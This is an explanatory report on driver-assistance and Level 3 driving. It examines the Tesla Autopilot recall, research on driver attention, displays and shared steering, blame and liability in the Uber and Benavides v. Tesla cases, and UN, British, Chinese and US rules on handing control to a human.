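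Volvo's reminders didn't clearly solve the problem either. Of the three groups who drove with Pilot Assist, the third was the most distracted, and it was the only one to drive after Volvo updated its attention reminder. The researchers couldn't say whether the update affected how distracted the drivers were. Both the Volvo and Tesla systems required hands on the wheel, so these studies don't show how drivers adapt to a camera that tracks their eyes.

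### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the US because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". When NHTSA closed its own investigation in April 2024, it also found that in some circumstances the controls and warnings were too weak for a system that needs constant supervision. The recall (23V-838) was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

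| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers accidentally switch off the steering while cruise control stays on | Added an optional setting that switches both off, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Made attention checks stricter near traffic controls |
| Drivers disengage from driving as soon as they turn Autopilot on | Increased monitoring just after activation |
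| Drivers lose attention later in the trip | Added a one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Alerts are too small or too low on the screen | Enlarged the text and moved it up, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

The first change was aimed at the kind of mode confusion that NHTSA had linked to 111 crashes. But Tesla left the new setting off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving.

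The suspension is the toughest part of the update, but it takes three forced shut-offs, each requiring three "strikes", so a driver needs at least nine strikes to be suspended. In the IIHS study, which used the older software, 16 warnings escalated to locking the driver out for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of them and three others for the remaining four. Tesla's new rule would probably have suspended only the first driver, because none of the others had more than two lockouts.

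On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on the road, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering. These are the same types of crash that led to the recall.

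The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it could still have made crashes less common. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how far the updated cars had driven. In May 2024 it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, and for the number of warnings the cars had given. Those figures would test the update much better than the crash count alone, if the comparison allowed for differences in where people drove.

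When NHTSA's testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. If that result holds generally, a driver could avoid some of the stricter monitoring by blocking the camera.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) by January 2026, so installation was not the obstacle. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query or published a conclusion, so there is still no official answer on whether the largest attempt to fix driver monitoring worked.

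### Showing drivers what the car has missed

Most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment were looking at the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. An alert to watch the road would not have corrected that expectation, but a display showing that the car had not detected the obstacle might have.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays in a driving simulator with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driver assistance. The graphics appeared over the driver's view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the path it planned to take, a third saw both, and a fourth had no display. Each group had 12 drivers, half driving by day and half at night.

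Each driver faced six silent failures in city traffic. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. The display either showed no box around the pedestrian or showed the car's planned path running straight through them, and no alarm sounded. To avoid a crash, the driver had to notice the problem and brake or steer.

After each event, drivers rated how well they had understood the situation and how much they trusted the system. Ratings of understanding averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7, while trust ratings averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91.

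| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 failures analysed. After taking awareness into account, Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the displays on success. They did find an indirect effect, which they estimated by multiplying two links. For the display of detected objects, the link from display to awareness was 0.840 and the link from awareness to a successful takeover was 0.512, on the model's own scale:

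0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by making drivers more aware. This is plausible, but the link between awareness and outcome is weak evidence that one caused the other. Drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, and someone who has just hit a pedestrian may well decide that they had not been very aware. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can distort the ratings. The study was also small and had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

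The hazard's visibility mattered more. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. Wang and colleagues write that drivers were more aware at night, but their statistics show lower awareness ratings at night.

The rise in trust is a reason for caution, because every driver who crashed in the Volvo experiment also reported high trust. A smooth green line showing the car's planned path could reassure a driver even when the path runs through an obstacle. Boxes around detected objects seem more promising, though the driver still has to notice when an obstacle has no box. The boxes also wouldn't reveal a failure caused by something like Ford's 65 mph rule, where the car may have detected the obstacle correctly.

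### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. With shared steering, the driver and the car turn the wheel together, and each can sense the other's force. With traded steering, only one of them steers at a time, and the car gives up control when the driver pushes the wheel hard enough.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of steering in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. They could steer but not brake. Each person made eight automated drives, four with each kind of steering. In every drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning and steered towards a collision.

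Drivers reacted faster with shared steering, by 1.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), a large difference. Their minimum time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer, a smaller gain. They also needed less peak force to steer and reported feeling more in control, though some disliked the car pulling against them.

The difference in reaction times may be partly due to how the researchers measured them. With shared steering, a reaction began when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the car's, while with traded steering it began when the driver took control from the car. A driver sharing the steering who was already resisting the wheel could therefore be counted as reacting quickly before noticing the motorcyclist. The gain in time to collision doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence that shared steering helped.

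George and colleagues call their results preliminary. The participants knew that the car might fail to detect things, and after a drive or two they had good reason to expect it. After months of uneventful driving, shared steering might help more, because a driver with nothing to do would be paying even less attention. It might also help less, if drivers learned to let their hands follow the wheel without thinking. A 90-minute simulator session is too short to show which would happen.

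The NTSB cites similar findings by Fuchs and others. Cars that let drivers adjust the steering with a lighter touch hold the centre of the lane less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. These cars are less relaxing to drive, which may make them hard to sell against a rival that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Shared steering can't be combined with hands-free driving.

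### Slower speeds, stronger braking and lockouts

Driving more slowly helps whether or not anyone is paying attention, because it leaves more time to detect a hazard and less speed to lose. Suppose a car can recognise a dark, stationary vehicle from only 60 metres away, and needs half a second to start braking at 7 m/s². The highest speed v from which it can stop in time is given by

0.5v + v² ÷ 14 = 60

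The answer is about 25.7 metres per second, or 57 mph. Ford lets BlueCruise run well above that speed hands-free, and at up to 113 mph with hands on the wheel. The NTSB wants Ford to reduce how far its speed assistant lets drivers exceed the speed limit, and wants manufacturers in general to set top speeds that match what their systems can do.

A low limit also has drawbacks. A car doing 57 mph among traffic doing 70 forces other drivers to brake or change lanes, and its owner may switch the system off. Matching the speed limit in work zones is easier to defend, because other drivers are supposed to be slowing down as well.

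The NTSB also recommends keeping automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. This would hardly inconvenience drivers, but it wouldn't have prevented either fatal Ford crash, since emergency braking was on in both and never activated. To prevent them, the system would have had to brake on weaker evidence, which would also make it brake more often when there is no hazard.

*U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. This suggests that manufacturers could accept somewhat more false braking than the most cautious designs allow, though it doesn't prove that more sensitive brakes would be safe at motorway speed, where a hard stop could cause a rear-end collision. Manufacturers have a reason to try more sensitive braking, because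 Euro NCAP now tests whether cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

Earlier takeover requests would give drivers more time, but the car would often have to send them on weaker evidence. Drivers would then get more unnecessary requests and might respond more slowly to a real one. Changing the timing also wouldn't help with silent failures, in which the car sends no request.

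Locking out inattentive drivers targets the people who ignore alerts most often. One driver in the IIHS study lost Autopilot for the rest of a trip 12 times in a month, so that penalty evidently did little to deter them, and a week's suspension may be more effective. But a suspended driver can still drive, and one who keeps using a phone does so without the car's help with steering. Lockouts also need accurate monitoring. If half of the alerts come while the driver is holding the wheel, some penalties will fall on people who were paying attention.

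If a driver doesn't respond to anything, perhaps because of a medical emergency, slowing the car is better than letting it continue at full speed. The Mach-E does this as its final step, but a car travelling at 10 km/h in a motorway lane is almost as much of an obstacle as the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Pulling onto the hard shoulder would usually be safer, but a Level 2 car might have to cross other lanes to get there, with nobody supervising it.

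## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

When neither the car nor the person supervising it prevents a crash, a court may have to divide the blame between that person and the company that designed the system. At Level 2, the driver bears most of the blame, though in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death. At Level 3, UN rules give the person about 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, but the car cannot issue a request for a hazard it has not detected. A British law will protect the person from prosecution while they respond.

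### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who supervises automation can end up protecting the technology by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person is blamed as the nearest human, but may have had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early headlines blamed on human error. The operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full.

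In aviation, for example, US certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot gets that time and the plane still crashes, the autopilot has by definition not failed, which leaves only the pilot to blame. The standards don't cover the possibility that the handover was badly designed.

Elish wrote about public blame and did not analyse legal liability, but expected blame to influence liability. Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians could not see. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, by which time the manufacturer was considered at fault. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the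 operator might face charges.

The usual argument for holding a supervising driver responsible is that the driver accepts a clear duty, can see the road, and can brake at any moment. Business and insurance groups defend Tesla with this argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They add that manufacturers would stop offering new safety technology if they had to pay for every reckless use of a product.

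The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A driver can accept a duty to supervise the car and fail in it, while the car's design makes that failure more likely. The driver's duty also doesn't determine what the company owes to bystanders, who never agreed to supervise the car.

### The prosecution of Uber's operator

Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the fatal Tempe crash. Arizona prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

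Only the operator, Vasquez, was prosecuted, which fits Elish's argument that blame falls on the nearest human, although the NTSB had also faulted how Uber assessed risk and supervised its operators. The case fits less well with Elish's claim that the person blamed had little control. Vasquez would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and her phone had been streaming a television show. An operator who had been watching the road and got half a second's notice would be a much better example of someone blamed despite having little control.

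Criminal law explains part of the imbalance. A civil court can divide fault between an operator and their employer, but a criminal court can't convict someone of part of an offence. Prosecutors can charge the company as well, but they have to prove that it committed a crime of its own, which is hard when many people each made a small contribution to the design.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's limit on that road was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured.

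According to the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor applied emergency braking. The two sides dispute whether pressing the accelerator had disabled that braking. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and showed a visual alert, which did not help the driver because he was looking at the floor.

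It would have been little use, because at 62 mph the car covered about 46 metres in that time and needed 55 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². But McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away if he had been looking. That would have given him about 9 seconds to start braking.

His testimony supports both sides. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping for signs was his job. He also believed that the car would not hit a parked vehicle. The drivers who crashed in Volvo's test-track experiment had also received correct instructions but held much the same wrong expectations.

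Tesla also had evidence that this driver was not supervising properly. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the fatal trip, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had software to keep Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

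Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought owners might have trouble finding Autopilot's risks in a manual shown on the car's touchscreen.

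In August 2025 the jury in Benavides found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. In an earlier Autopilot trial, according to Marquette Law School, a driver who had been drinking sued Tesla, and the jury cleared the company. The victims in Benavides had played no part in operating the car.

### How much Tesla has to pay

Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

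Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have published a decision since.

Florida judges a product's design by what was technically possible when it was made. The Chamber argues in its brief that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false braking. False braking is a real trade-off, but the argument about what was standard is weaker for the other two safeguards, a driver-facing camera and a limit to mapped motorways. These were rare, but a manufacturer could clearly build them, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise with both since 2017.

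A better argument for Tesla is that the safeguards might not have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. One of them, Mary Cummings, agreed that it would be speculation to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Drivers of ordinary cars also run that stop sign. But few people would reach for the floor at 62 mph unless they thought the car was steering itself.

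The punitive award may be easier to overturn than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, since punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, and a company can behave badly while causing a third of the harm. The main dispute is whether Tesla behaved badly.

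The size of the award is also in question. The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The result depends on which compensation the court counts. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, so

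200 ÷ 42.6 ≈ 4.7

and a limit of three would cut the punitive award to about $128 million. But if $42.6 million is 33% of the victims' losses, the total is about $129 million. Measured against that, the award is only 1.6 times the compensation and already within the limit.

### What UN rules demand at Level 3

Approval rules apply before a car goes on sale, whereas a verdict comes years after a crash. The main approval rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 and added rules on changing lanes.

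The regulation requires the car to handle all situations, including failures, while the system is on, according to a copy published by MarkLines, an automotive data firm. The car must keep checking that the person is in the seat, belted and available to drive. When the person needs to take over, the car issues a takeover request and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds.

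If the person has not taken over within 10 seconds of the car's request, the car can begin to stop by itself. It can begin sooner after a severe failure. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 30 metres per second, it travels 300 metres during the 10 seconds and another 112 metres while braking at that limit, so it stops about 412 metres past the point where it made the request.

Ten seconds is longer than the 2.7 seconds that drivers take on average to brake or steer, but shorter than the 35–40 seconds they can need to steer steadily again. The more important protection is that the car has to keep driving in the meantime. A pilot who ignores a failing autopilot may crash, but if a Level 3 driver ignores a request to take over, the car should simply stop. This removes much of the problem that Elish describes, provided that the system detects that it needs help.

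Regulation 157 also covers drivers who intervene wrongly. The driver can normally override the system at any time, but the car may weaken or ignore an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. If a Level 3 driver floored the accelerator towards a house, as the driver in Katy did in a Level 2 car, the software could weaken or ignore that input.

### What UN rules demand at Level 2

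UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed together. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that drivers keep all their responsibility when using such a system. They are expected to be in control at all times, and the text states that a system may fail to recognise some conditions. The regulation also distinguishes requirements that a system must always meet from those it can't be expected to meet in every situation.

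The regulation leaves the driver responsible but requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. The car must give its first alert within 5 seconds of the driver looking away, the same interval Ford uses. If the driver doesn't respond to a series of stronger alerts, the car must stop. The manufacturer must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

None of this guarantees the driver any time to deal with a silent failure, but the driver is responsible for correcting it whether they have 8 seconds or half a second.

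### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for cars that do all of the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules don't cover Level 2 systems. Countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the first treaty, the requirements become UN Regulation 185, and a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second treaty, which has no mutual recognition of approvals. UN officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

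This approach differs from Regulation 157's fixed times. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe enough to sell. According to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, audits of how the company manages safety, and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests.

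According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that depends on a person as its fallback must check that they are ready before giving them control. If they are missing or don't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition". This term avoids Koopman's objection to the older "minimal risk condition".

A safety case can address silent failures, which a 10-second rule can't. An authority could ask a company how often its perception system misses a stopped vehicle without detecting the error, and refuse approval if the rate is too high. But the company gathers most of the evidence and writes the argument, so the quality of the review will depend largely on whether officials have the expertise to challenge them.

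### Britain's protection for the person in the seat

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more clearly than any other law discussed here. It applies to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. Under the Act, someone who sits at the controls while such a car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. The company that vouches for the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator instead.

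Despite this protection, the user-in-charge must be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car issues a takeover request, they lose their immunity if they don't take control within a set period. The car must still deal safely with a person who fails to respond.

Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A bereaved family therefore doesn't have to prove in court what the software did. The family in Benavides spent more than four years doing that before it got a verdict.

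The government aims to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. In May 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described the older system, in which ministers keep a list of cars that count as self-driving.

The Act gives a Level 2 driver no immunity, even in a car that steers, changes lanes and stops for traffic lights by itself, while a person in an authorised car that behaves almost identically may read while it drives. Drivers could easily confuse the two, so the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that suggests it can drive itself. Companies also commit an offence if they mislead the regulator about safety, which would have been relevant to Cruise's silence about the dragging.

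### China's pilots and standards

China has moved towards stricter rules for Level 2 and cautious trials of Level 3. In April 2025, its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2, planned to apply from 2027, that would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Regulation 171 has similar aims, but China is not a party to the treaty behind it.

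In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for trials on public roads. The Changan model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, could drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain Beijing roads. Designated companies operate the cars, so the trials don't yet show how the authorities would treat a private owner who missed a request to take over.

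A late request is less dangerous at these low speeds. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 metres from 50 km/h, compared with 64 metres from 108 km/h. China's representative told the UN group in January 2026 that the national regulation for higher automation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

Shenzhen's compensation rules protect drivers less than Britain's do. Under its 2022 regulations, the driver of an automated car is liable to the victim first when the car is at fault, and can then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. But the driver has to prove that the software failed, which is difficult without the manufacturer's data.

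### The American approach

The United States has no federal rule on how a car must hand control to a person. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which sets a takeover period or requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. If a system turns out to be dangerous, NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall. The Autopilot recall of December 2023 came more than seven years after the fatal Williston crash.

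The emergency-braking standard due in September 2029 is an exception because it applies in advance and doesn't depend on the driver's attention, so it could prevent some crashes after a silent failure at any level of automation, at least at speeds up to 62 mph.

In letters sent on 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to have the kind of driver monitoring that the NTSB recommended to Ford. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines covering top speeds, complacency and misuse. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA does not appear to have proposed a rule in response.

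The US voted for the new global rules, but that doesn't make them American law. Under NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that votes for such rules is expected to start its own process for adopting them, but can decline if it explains why in writing. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require a safety case for automated cars and allow many more without manual controls. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

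States decide who counts as the driver and who pays. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. When a person is in the driver's seat, the legal outcome can depend on the state, the prosecutor and the jury.

### When the request comes too late

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 30 metres per second doesn't detect a stopped lorry until it is 60 metres away, and only then prompts the person, who is reading, to take over. The person has 2 seconds before the car reaches the lorry. Even with instant braking at 7 m/s², the car would need 64 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent the crash, and only the car has a realistic chance of making it less severe.

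| Rules | Who is responsible | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Left to national law | How an approval test can find hazards that the car will miss |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The person is immune and the insurer pays the victim | How to judge a person who grabs the wheel and swerves into someone else |
| China | The operating company in the current trials, the driver first in Shenzhen | What a private Level 3 owner would have to prove |
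| United States | Depends on state law and the court | Whether a jury would treat a 2-second request as a fair one |

In Britain, the human backup is safest from prosecution if they do nothing. If they take the wheel, they become the driver again, in a situation that the software created. A court could reasonably consider what a careful driver would have managed in the 2 seconds available, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against taking the wheel.

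At Level 2, the driver was responsible for responding to the lorry from the moment it came into view. Benavides shows that a manufacturer can still share the blame, but only after a victim sues and obtains the data.

In all of these places, the outcome depends on when the car asked the driver to take over. A driver who ignored a warning for 10 seconds and one who got it 2 seconds before impact may both have failed to brake, and only a record of when the car asked can distinguish the two cases. The new UN rules require automated cars to store such data. The NTSB made a similar recommendation for American cars in 2017. In March 2026 it closed that recommendation and classed the government's response as unacceptable. It then asked again for new Level 2 cars to record when the system was on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had.
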